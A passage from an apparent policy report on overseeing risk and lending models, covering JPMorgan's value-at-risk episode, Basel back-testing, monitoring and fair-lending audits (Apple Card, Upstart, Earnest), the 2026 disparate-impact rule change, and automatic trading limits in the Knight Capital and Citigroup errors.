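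In late 2011, the bank's management told the division that held the derivatives to reduce its risk-weighted assets. Selling enough derivatives to do this would have cost an estimated $400 million or more. A senior trader proposed cutting risk-weighted assets by $7 billion through changes to the models and by $2 billion through changes to the bank's holdings.

In January 2012, the division's value-at-risk exceeded its own limit and the limit for the whole bank for four days in a row. Instead of selling, staff rushed through a new model they had already been developing. The bank's internal model reviewers approved it despite open questions about how it worked. On its first day, the model cut the division's value-at-risk by 50%.

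The traders were now well within their limits, and by the end of March they had increased the face value of the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion. The bank reinstated the old model in May. It later admitted that the new model had relied on spreadsheets into which staff entered trading data by hand, and that errors in the data and formulas had caused it to understate the risk.

At the end of February, another of the bank's models had estimated that the division could lose $6.3 billion in a bad year, which was close to the eventual loss. A senior risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage".

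The affair is better evidence about oversight inside the bank than about how well supervisors judge models. The OCC, the bank's main supervisor, found afterwards that JPMorgan was using 40 value-at-risk models that its own validators had disapproved. The bank had also failed to get the OCC's approval for a calculation it used on this portfolio. But public reports showed that the division's risk figure had halved, and according to Levin no regulator objected at the time. Even without understanding the model, an examiner could have asked why the figure had halved overnight when the bank had sold nothing.

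### The Basel back-test

Staff at JPMorgan argued for replacing the old model because losses should have exceeded its figure on at least five days in 100, but had not done so once in the previous year. If each day is independent, this is strong evidence that the model was too strict. It does not show that a model giving half the figure would be right, especially for a portfolio about to triple.

The Basel rules include a formal version of this comparison, a back-test of the trading models that banks use for capital:

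1. Each day, the bank records its 99% value-at-risk.
2. It then compares that figure with the day's actual result. A larger loss is an *exception*.
3. After 250 trading days, about a year, it counts the exceptions. A correct model should have 2.5 on average.
4. Zero to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

Under the original rules, a bank in the green zone needed capital of at least three times its value-at-risk. The multiple rose through the yellow zone and reached four in the red zone, where supervisors presumed the model was faulty.

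If the chance of an exception is *p* each day and days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For a correct model, *p* is 1%. Adding up the chances of zero to four exceptions gives 89%, so a correct model leaves the green zone in about 11% of years through bad luck.

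If a model meant to provide 99% confidence provides only 98%, losses will exceed its figure five times a year on average, twice as often as they should. The model still has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of mistake for the other:

| Exceptions that raise an alarm | Correct model raises a false alarm | 98% model escapes notice |
|---|---|---|
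| 4 or more | 24% | 26% |
| 5 or more (yellow zone) | 11% | 44% |
| 7 or more | 1% | 76% |
| 10 or more (red zone) | 0.02% | 97% |

Suppose a supervisor oversees 100 correct models and 100 faulty ones that provide only 98% coverage. In a typical year, the Basel threshold flags 11 of the correct models and 56 of the faulty ones, missing the other 44. A bank with a flagged model can truthfully argue that good models sometimes fail the test, and the supervisor cannot tell from the count alone whether the bank's model is one of them.

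More data reduces both kinds of mistake. With 1,000 days and an alarm at 15 exceptions, false alarms fall to about 8% and misses to about 10%. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and the bank may change its model or portfolio several times in that period. Real exceptions also tend to cluster when markets are turbulent, so a calm year provides even less evidence about a model than the calculated error rates imply.

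### Limiting what a model can save

Levin urged regulators to give banks less discretion over their models. The Basel Committee agreed to changes in that direction in 2017. The main one was an *output floor*, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its total risk-weighted assets. Once the floor is fully in force, that total cannot be less than 72.5% of what the standard approach would give.

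If the standard approach produces risk-weighted assets of €100 billion and the bank's models produce €50 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. Its minimum capital is then €5.8 billion instead of €4 billion. The supervisor can apply this rule without knowing whether the models are wrong or whether any error was deliberate.

The package also raised the minimum default risk that a bank may assign to a company from 0.03% to 0.05%. That would have done little to correct the German understatement, since the safest quarter of loans already had an average estimate of 0.06%, and their actual default rate was almost ten times as high. Banks may also no longer use their own estimates of how much they would lose in a default for some types of loan that rarely default.

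The floor may require a bank whose loans really are very safe to hold as much capital as one with somewhat riskier loans, which brings back part of the problem with flat charges. And because the floor applies to a bank's total, the bank can still understate the risk of some loans if its other estimates are high enough.

Countries have adopted the package at different speeds. In the European Union, the floor started at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with longer relief for some loans. Britain's version is due to start in January 2027. American regulators proposed in 2023 to stop banks altogether from using their own credit models to calculate capital requirements, but the Federal Reserve said in 2024 that it would rewrite the proposal.

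Supervisors could instead write the models themselves. Behn and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their behaviour to any fixed model and make it less accurate. Plosser and Santos suggest penalising inaccuracy, so that a bank expects to lose more from a biased estimate than from honest reporting. Supervisors would still need evidence of bias to impose such penalties, and a year of back-testing often provides too little.

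### What carries over to lending decisions

A lender has less reason to understate default risk in a model it uses to choose customers than in one it uses to calculate its capital requirement. For example, the card lender makes $300 on a customer who repays and loses $1,700 on one who defaults. If its model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 86% when the true chance is 82%, the lender expects to make $20 but loses $60 on average. A bank that understates the same risk in its capital model can still charge the borrower an interest rate that reflects the true risk, as the German banks seem to have done.

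This protection is weaker if someone else bears the loss, for example if the lender sells its loans soon after making them. It also does not prevent harm that costs the lender little, such as refusing applicants just below its cut-off. A lender therefore has more reason to mislead a supervisor about how its model treats different groups, or about whether the lender looked for a fairer model, than about how many borrowers will default.

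The capital cases count against the third premise as it stands. Supervisors approved models that understated risk, and the models understated it more at banks that had more to gain. It is easier to defend a weaker premise, that supervisors can find misleading models when they compare firms with one another and with outcomes, and have the staff to follow up. For lending, a supervisor could run the same invented applications through several lenders' models, much as Plosser and Santos compared banks on the same loan. It could also insist on seeing the estimates a lender uses to approve and price loans, instead of figures prepared for the examiner.

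Consumer lenders also produce far more evidence than a trading desk with 2.5 expected exceptions a year. A lender that predicts a 3% default rate among 700,000 new card customers expects about 21,000 defaults. If the true rate is 4%, it will see about 28,000. The extra 7,000 are too many to attribute to chance, although the cause could be a worse economy rather than a bad model.

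## Monitoring and auditing lending models in use

A card lender can eventually tell from its default figures that its model is badly wrong, but the full two-year figures come too late for most of the people the model misjudged. The fourth premise of the case against sign-off is that when design review misses a problem, monitoring finds it soon enough. A lender that wants earlier warning must also monitor other records.

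| What the lender tracks | A possible warning | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The share of files with no credit limit jumps from 2% to 6% | The same day |
| Scores | More applicants than usual fall into the lowest band | Days |
| Approval rates | Approvals drop in one state but nowhere else | Days or weeks |
| Overrides | Reviewers start reversing three times as many refusals | Weeks |
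| Complaints | Several women report lower limits than their husbands | Weeks or months |
| Defaults | More borrowers stop paying than the model predicted | Months or years |

The quickest warnings are the hardest to interpret. For example, a sudden rise in applications with missing credit limits may mean that a data feed has broken, or only that the lender has started advertising to customers of a bank that never reports limits. Overrides and complaints arrive more slowly, but they come from people who may know something about an application that isn't in the model's data.

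### Measuring drift

Lenders commonly measure a change in scores with the *population stability index*. The lender sorts applicants into score bands. For each band, *e* is the share of applicants the lender expects there, usually based on the data behind the model, and *a* is the actual share among recent applicants. The index is the sum, over all the bands, of

(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

A band adds a positive amount whether its share has risen or fallen, so changes in different bands can't cancel out.

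The simplest case has two bands that each held half of the applicants when the developers built the model. Now 60% of applicants are in the lower band and 40% are in the upper. The lower band adds 0.1 × ln(1.2), or 0.018, to the index, and the upper band adds −0.1 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, for a total of about 0.04.

A common rule of thumb treats a population stability index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift, so many lenders would ignore a reading of 0.04. But if the approval cut-off is at the boundary between the two score bands, the lender is now refusing 100,000 more of its million applicants a year. Those extra refusals may be correct if riskier people are applying, but they still need an explanation.

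The index can also raise a false alarm when there are few applicants. With ten equal bands and 100 applications a month, chance alone produces an average reading of about 0.09.

A more basic limitation is that the index measures only change, so it cannot detect an error that was present from the start. If the model has always misread missing credit limits, its scores will look stable. A fault that began midway through the model's life would also be hard to see. Wrongly refusing 4,000 people a year would lower the approval rate from 70% to 69.6%, and an index with one band on each side of the cut-off would rise by less than 0.0001. Tracking the input itself works better. If the share of files with no limit doubled from 2% to 4%, the index for that field would be only 0.014, but an alarm set to go off when any field's missing values double would catch the change.

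Drift can also happen with no change in scores. When a large employer closes, its former workers keep their old credit scores until they start missing payments. The lender sees the usual mix of scores, but a score of 655 now means a higher risk than before. The lender can detect this only from loan outcomes or from someone who has read about the closure.

### How many files to sample

A lender can also have auditors read a random sample of past decisions. The sample of 1,000 files described earlier estimates a 4% error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, the number of files needed is

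*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

For an error rate of 4% and a margin of half a percentage point, *n* is about 5,900, which is under 1% of the lender's applications. At ten minutes each, one person could read them in about six months, whereas signing off every application takes 100 people all year. A lender with ten million applications would need almost exactly the same sample size, so the share of applications that needs auditing falls as a lender grows.

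The sample would contain about 236 wrong decisions. If the missing-limit fault causes 4,000 wrong refusals a year, around 24 of the 236 would come from it, and an auditor who sorted the errors by cause would probably notice so many files with the same blank field.

Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose another fault wrongly refuses 100 people a year. Each of their files has a 0.59% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.9941 to the power of 100, or about 55%. If one appears, it is a single file among 236 errors, and nothing marks it as part of a pattern. The lender would need to read about 29,500 files just to have a 95% chance of including one with this fault.

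Taking extra files from unusual groups helps more than enlarging the whole sample. If all 100 people were among 2,000 applicants who had recently moved from abroad, a sample of 500 from that group would include about 25 of them. Somebody has to think of that group first, and validators face the same difficulty when they choose their tests. Complaints are a good source of ideas about which groups to sample.

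Auditors, like reviewers, need information the model did not have, such as the woman's card statement. If they only reread the model's inputs, they will underestimate the error rate. Checking those inputs against other records will take them longer than ten minutes a file.

### Outcomes that come late or never

Lenders can learn something from repayments before the full two years have passed by grouping loans by the month they were made and comparing the groups at the same age. The card lender approves about 58,000 customers a month. If 0.5% of them, or about 290, usually miss a payment in their first three months, a monthly group in which 350 do so is well outside the normal variation of about 17 either way. The lender could therefore start investigating about four months after making the loans. Early missed payments are a fairly good sign of fraud and excessive limits, but a weaker sign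 of which borrowers will struggle in the second year. Khoei's account of the pandemic also suggests that relief programmes can hide missed payments altogether.

Errors are harder to detect among the 300,000 people the lender refuses each year, because nobody can observe whether they would have repaid. Wrong approvals eventually show up in the repayment data as losses, but wrong refusals don't show up at all, so a model that is far too harsh on some group may have excellent default figures. Retraining doesn't correct this, since the new data contain few or no loans to that group.

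The repayment records of people who were only just approved can help reveal the fault. Some applicants with unreported credit limits pass the cut-off despite it because the rest of their record is very good. If these applicants repay much better than their scores predict, the model is probably refusing similar people just below the cut-off.

The lender could also approve 1,000 refused applicants at random and track whether they repay. If 70% of them repay, at a profit of $300 each, and the rest default, at a loss of $1,700 each, the experiment costs about $300,000. But only about 13 of the 1,000 would be people who had been wrongly refused because of the missing-limit fault, which is too few to learn much about them. An experiment restricted to refused applicants with no limit on file would be cheaper and more informative, but the lender would have to suspect already that the missing limits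 were a problem.

The fourth premise therefore holds for only some faults. Monitoring should catch a broken data feed within days and a surge of bad loans within months, but it may never catch a rule that wrongly refuses a few hundred people a year. A lender has to rely on design tests and on applicants who object to find such faults.

### Automated home valuations

Models that estimate the value of a home are easier to audit, because the home often sells soon afterwards and auditors can compare the price with the estimate. A home usually sells even if the lender refuses the first buyer, so auditors are missing fewer outcomes.

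Six US agencies adopted a rule on automated valuation models in 2024 that took effect in October 2025. Mortgage lenders that use such a model when deciding on a loan secured by a borrower's main home must have controls that include random-sample testing and reviews. The controls must also protect against data manipulation and conflicts of interest, and support compliance with anti-discrimination law. The rule lets each lender set the sample size, test frequency and pass mark.

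A modest sample can be useful for checking a model's estimates of home values. If 80% of the estimates in a random sample of 400 recent sales are within 10% of the sale price, the true share is probably between 76% and 84%. The lender should test estimates made before the seller advertised the home, because estimates that use the asking price will make the model look more accurate than it is for refinancing, where there is no asking price.

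### Measuring discrimination

American law distinguishes two kinds of lending discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, or a close substitute for one. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without enough justification. A model that doesn't use race can still have a disparate impact.

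Auditors often begin with the approval-rate ratio, also called the adverse impact ratio. If a lender approves 75% of white applicants and 63% of Black applicants, the ratio is 63/75, or 0.84. Under a rule of thumb from employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, but some lenders use 0.90. This lender would have to investigate only under the stricter threshold.

The ratio is less informative when a lender approves nearly everyone. If it approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, which passes both thresholds, although the second group is five times as likely to be refused.

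An auditor must also decide whether to compare all applicants or only those with similar credit records. These can give opposite answers about the same model:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with strong credit records | 70% | 46% |
| Approved, among those with strong records | 90% | 90% |
| Approved, among those with weak records | 40% | 40% |
| Approved, among all applicants | 75% | 63% |

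The second comparison shows no problem, because applicants with similar records do equally well in both groups. Only the first comparison, with its ratio of 0.84, raises the question of whether the lender could predict repayment about as well using information that puts Group B at less of a disadvantage.

### The Apple Card investigation

In 2019, customers complained on social media that the Apple Card, then three months old and issued by Goldman Sachs, gave women lower credit limits than men. New York's financial regulator began an investigation that November and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The regulator's staff reviewed several thousand pages of records and interviewed witnesses and applicants, according to Crowdfund Insider (2021). They also analysed underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no evidence of unlawful disparate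 treatment or disparate impact, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021).

Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had comparable outcomes, according to FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*. This is strong evidence against the original accusation, and individual complaints could not have provided it. A husband and wife who share their finances can have very different credit records, for instance if most of the family's loans are in his name, so unequal credit limits for one couple don't show that the lender considered sex.

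Comparing people with equivalent records does not examine the records themselves. The head of the department said the use of credit scoring and the laws against lending discrimination needed strengthening. Banking Dive reports that the department also criticised customer service and a lack of transparency, and that during the investigation the companies changed a policy that had made approved customers wait six months to appeal their credit terms.

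### How lenders test their own models

The lenders Black and colleagues interviewed run such tests routinely. For loans other than mortgages, they generally have no record of an applicant's race, so they estimate it from surname and address. Many lenders adopted this method after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, indicated that it was acceptable. Most test only for race and sex, although the law also protects other characteristics, such as age and national origin.

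Lenders have no agreed test for disparities between groups. Some use approval-rate ratios or differences in average scores. One compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't widen the existing gap between groups. But past default rates cover only people whom lenders approved, so they don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Another lender often skips statistical tests of models that use ordinary credit data, partly because its staff aren't sure what they would change in response to the results.

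If a test finds a disparity, most of the lenders look for a *less discriminatory algorithm*, meaning a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. They usually retrain the model without each input in turn and note the effect on accuracy and the gap. Several interviewees considered this method outdated. In a complex model, the remaining inputs may together contain most of the information in the one removed, so removing it changes little. A few lenders instead build thousands of candidate models with different settings and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best.

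Developers often can't help make a lending model fairer because many lenders keep demographic data from them, to avoid any suggestion that race influenced the design. Some lenders also withhold the test results. An engineer described being told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. One lender lets developers run an automatic bias check but limits the number of runs, in case they use it to infer applicants' race.

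Business managers make the final decision, and many accept almost no loss of performance. One measure of performance is the largest gap between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who fall below the same score. If 70% of defaulters but 20% of repayers score below 640, and no other score gives a larger gap, the measure is 0.5. According to one interviewee, some modellers with a model at 0.5 would reject a fairer alternative at 0.49.

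This interviewee pointed out that lenders often let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they can't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because a lender may accept deterioration to avoid the cost of retraining and still prefer the more accurate of two models that are both ready to use.

Black and colleagues didn't interview anyone from smaller lenders. People who work in compliance have reason to describe it favourably, so their unflattering accounts are more convincing. One engineer said that many institutions want a "credible performance" of the search for a better model, and that this is quite different from wanting to find one.

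### The monitorship of Upstart

Upstart, a lending platform whose AI models use education and other data to approve and price consumer loans, gave outsiders an unusually close look at this process. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that borrowers who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. That December the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Their agreement, published by NAACP LDF (2020), let the monitor choose the tests after reviewing what data Upstart held.

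Before the testing started, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It adjusted the income measure so that minority-serving colleges and other colleges were equal on average.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) summarizes the firm's more than three years of work as monitor. The monitor found no evidence that any single input acted as a close substitute for race, national origin, sex or age, but its test could not rule out substitutes that the model forms internally by combining several inputs. It also found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates. Unlike the Apple Card comparison, this one did not adjust for differences in creditworthiness. Such a gap is a reason to look for a fairer model, though Relman Colfax stressed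 that it is not a violation by itself.

The monitor found an alternative that would probably have been good enough while reducing the disparity. But Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor could only recommend a method for future versions.

Upstart adopted most of the recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a ratio is below 0.90. It has also developed a search technique that it considers more effective, but because of the cost, it generally plans to use it only when the ratio is below 0.80. Models with ratios between 0.80 and 0.90 would generally get the older search.

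Upstart and its monitor could not agree on how much accuracy Upstart should give up for a fairer model. Suppose the current model scores 0.800 on an accuracy measure, and its true performance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.790 to 0.810. A fairer model scores 0.795. The monitor would accept the fairer model because its score is within the current model's range. Upstart would test both models on the same applicants and estimate the difference directly. It might find that the fairer model is worse by between 0.003 and 0.007, and reject it.

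Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another, because testing both on the same people removes much of the random variation. The monitor's method also has a drawback if the range reflects how much data there is, because a lender with less data would have a wider range and would have to accept a larger loss of accuracy.

However, a real difference can be too small to matter. The monitor found the two models practically indistinguishable at predicting default, but its estimates of the effect on Upstart's wider business were mixed. Upstart answered that it depends on outside lenders and investors, who are very sensitive to accuracy. The parties might have made more progress if they had first agreed how many dollars of expected profit to give up for a given reduction in the gap.

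The monitor accepted that a court might agree with Upstart that a lender can refuse a fairer model if it performs any worse than the original. But developers build the original model to score as high as possible on the chosen measure, so a fairer one will usually score slightly lower. Under Upstart's standard, a lender could search carefully for fairer models after every update and almost never adopt one.

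### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its use of AI models and other practices. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk that its models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). It also alleged that the company had not tested the models for discriminatory effects or properly overseen employees' overrides (National Law Review, *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations*).

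Earnest's models had worked in three stages since 2014 and applied "knockout rules" that rejected some applicants early, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). An audit of credit scores can easily miss the effect of such rules. If a lender refuses 10% of applicants before scoring them, a comparison of scores leaves those people out and can't show whether the rule affected some groups more than others. It also misses the effect of overrides, which change the result after scoring. Auditors should therefore compare everyone who applied with everyone who got a loan, and then work out which stage causes any gap.

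Massachusetts's settlement with the student loan company Earnest Operations requires a detailed governance structure, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) adds that Earnest must report regularly on its compliance. The state's complaint was mainly about missing tests and controls. An enforcer can show that these are missing much more easily than it can show that a fairer model would have approved a particular applicant.

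### Disparate-impact law in 2026

Federal legal pressure to run these tests has weakened. The main statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers every kind of credit. From 1977, the regulation under it indicated that Congress intended lenders to answer for the effects of their practices as well as their intentions. In April 2026, the CFPB removed this "effects test" from the regulation and added a statement that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact claims. The change took effect on 21 July.

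The CFPB explains its reasoning in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the agency points out that the Act lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other civil rights laws. The agency also worries that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims will start to consider race or avoid useful innovations. Opponents of the change reply that committee reports from the 1970s show that Congress intended an effects test. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments came from individuals, and most commenters opposed the change.

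An agency's reading does not bind the courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether this Act prohibits disparate impact. Earlier case law is also disputed. The CFPB's proposal stated that no court had specifically ruled on the question, while Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that the Act does prohibit disparate impact. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether judges will agree with the agency. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the second lawsuit seeking to overturn the rule, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

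The rule leaves disparate treatment illegal for all lenders, so they still have reason to check their inputs for substitutes for race. Disparate-impact claims remain available for mortgages because the Supreme Court recognised them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. The rule makes the most difference for credit cards, car loans and other lending that Act doesn't cover.

States are diverging from the federal government. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage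 Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

The change affects whether lenders run the tests at all. One lawyer whom Black and colleagues interviewed said the lender would not do its reviews without the legal risk. Another explained that testing without a legal duty can even add to a lender's risk, presumably because a record of a known disparity could help someone who sues. Lenders will keep monitoring for losses whatever the law says, since they want to be repaid, but monitoring for discrimination depends much more on an outside requirement.

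### Who audits, and whether lenders can prepare

Outsiders prompted two of these inquiries. Customers' online complaints led to the Apple Card investigation, and an advocacy group's report led to the monitorship of Upstart. Neither the customers nor the advocacy group could settle the matter themselves, because they did not have the lender's model or the full set of applications.

The lender's own staff have the best access but the least independence. The Upstart monitor had independence and good access, but only because the company consented, and it could not impose its main recommendation. Supervisors can demand data and order changes. The CFPB, for example, required Upstart to give notice before significantly changing its model and to report how its customers and the model's performance changed over time. But federal fair lending examinations are confidential. Black and colleagues note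 that this may make lenders more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how good the examinations are.

It also leaves supervision vulnerable to policy changes. Before the CFPB changed its regulation, it told staff in a memo not to pursue bias cases based only on statistical evidence. According to Black and colleagues, that practically ended its disparate impact reviews.

Lenders can prepare for an audit by making their lending fairer or by doing things that only improve the audit result. Interviewees described memos for examiners that list a model's variables, its test results and the reasons for rejecting any fairer alternative. Such a memo is useful if it records a serious search for alternatives, but a lender can also write one after a search that had little chance of finding any.

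Lenders that know the audit threshold can aim for it. The results of Blattner and colleagues suggest that a lender could pass at the cut-off it shows the auditor and then change the cut-off. A lender that can choose which months of data to submit can also pick those with favourable results. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a true approval-rate ratio of 0.84 will usually be measured as somewhere between 0.79 and 0.89 because of chance variation.

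The auditor can prevent much of this by choosing a past period and drawing the sample. The lender has already sent those decisions, so it can't handle the sampled cases more carefully than the rest. This requires the lender to keep a log of every application, including those it refused before scoring, with the inputs, the score, the cut-off, any override and the version of the model. The version matters because, as with Upstart, the model may have changed by the time the auditor reaches a conclusion. With the log, the auditor can still find the people the old version refused.

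## Automatic limits on trades, payments and AI agents

When an audit reveals a fault, a lender can still reopen the applications it wrongly refused, but a trading firm may lose hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone works out what is going wrong. According to the first half of the fifth premise in the case against sign-off, firms and supervisors can prevent such catastrophes without having a person approve every decision.

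Preventing faulty transactions requires oversight at the transaction level, because design review can miss the fault and an audit comes too late. Software can provide this oversight by comparing each order with a limit, which takes a fraction of a second and works the same way however busy the day is.

### Warnings, blocks, caps, switches and halts

Automatic controls on trading differ in what they stop and in who can override them.

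| Control | What it does | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, or soft block | Alerts the trader, who can dismiss it | Any order the trader believes is right |
| Hard block | Rejects an order that breaks a limit; nobody on the trading desk can override it | Many small wrong orders |
| Cap on total exposure | Adds up orders and positions, and rejects new orders above a set total | Losses below the cap |
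| Kill switch | Cancels waiting orders or shuts a system down | Trades that have already gone through |
| Trading halt | The exchange stops trading for everyone, in one share or the whole market | Errors that move prices too little to trigger it |

Suppose a firm blocks any order above $1 million, and a faulty program sends 5,000 orders of $20,000 each. Every order is below the limit, so the firm buys $100 million of shares it does not want. A $10 million cap on the program's total purchases would stop it after 500 orders.

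### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, describes Knight's failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight installed new router code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. It used the same yes-or-no marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight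 had no written procedure requiring a check.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

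Human sign-off would not have prevented this. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the 212 customer orders, and the roughly 1,500 trades a second that followed were too fast for anyone to approve.

The people watching the system did little better. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to customers' orders. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to fix the problem while the router was still running by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but this activated Power Peg on those servers too.

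The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that pace, they would have passed $2 million within a second, and even a $200 million cap would have stopped the orders after about 80 seconds. If Knight had lost 7% of that smaller position, the same share it actually lost, the loss would have been about $14 million.

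The SEC also suggests comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it. This would probably have worked better than a cap. A router that keeps buying after it has filled an order is faulty whatever the dollar amount, so no one has to choose the right limit.

### Citigroup in May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value of the shares and another for the number of units of a share index. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

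The trader then checked the value in another field on the screen. The index price feed was down and the software had used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. As with Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders, the check repeated the original mistake and so did not catch it.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only 18 visible at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The software did not require the trader to scroll down, and the trader dismissed every warning that traders were allowed to dismiss. One warning was meant for this kind of error and appeared whenever a basket exceeded $100 million, but it could not show the total without the price data. A final confirmation box did show a total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

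Automatic controls stopped most of the basket:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks reject the largest orders | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejects orders with missing data or in closed markets | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspends orders after selling begins | $163 billion |
| Orders remain open until the trader cancels them | $24.6 billion |

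Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation and lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes. A market-wide halt might not have helped, because such halts usually require a larger fall. For example, American exchanges first stop all share trading when the S&P 500 is down 7% in a day.

The loss would have been much larger if Citigroup's trading algorithm had not been spreading the sales over the whole day. That left time to step in, but the monitoring staff did not. The usual team was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order. That desk took no action on 284 alerts about oversized orders while it called colleagues and read the news to find out why the market was falling. At a second team, software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the PRA's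 *Final Notice* (2024). That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

The trader discovered the error about 11 minutes after placing the order, when a separate risk system showed that the desk had sold far more than it had bought. The trader had expected the opposite. The trader had clicked through the warnings but acted quickly on the risk system's figure.

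Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. By 2022 the limit was $4 billion, which would have stopped the entire order, but Citigroup had never introduced the block in London. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

### What each level could have caught

| Level | Knight | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction: a person | Nothing, since the customer orders were correct | The wrong total in the final confirmation box |
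| Transaction: software | Orders going out that matched none coming in; positions above a cap | A basket above a total limit |
| Design | The server without new code; the missing counting function | The missing block in London; the effect of a failed price feed |
| Audit | The gaps behind an earlier trading error | Weak controls behind earlier errors; an outdated limit |

Citigroup might have caught the problem by following a test order through all its systems, but the PRA found that the firm tested them only one at a time. The order screen, price feed and trading algorithm could each pass a separate test without revealing what would happen when the feed failed and someone typed a number into the wrong field.

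Both firms had earlier warnings. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Citigroup lost $2.7 million in 2018 when it bought 2 million shares for a client without making the matching sale. That year its internal auditors tested 19 controls on the desk that later made the $444 billion error, and only three were automated. The PRA repeatedly told Citigroup that its trading controls were poor. The firm fixed most of the problems its auditors had raised, but the basket limit was still missing.

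An automatic limit can also become outdated. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error, when Citigroup lowered it back to 5%.

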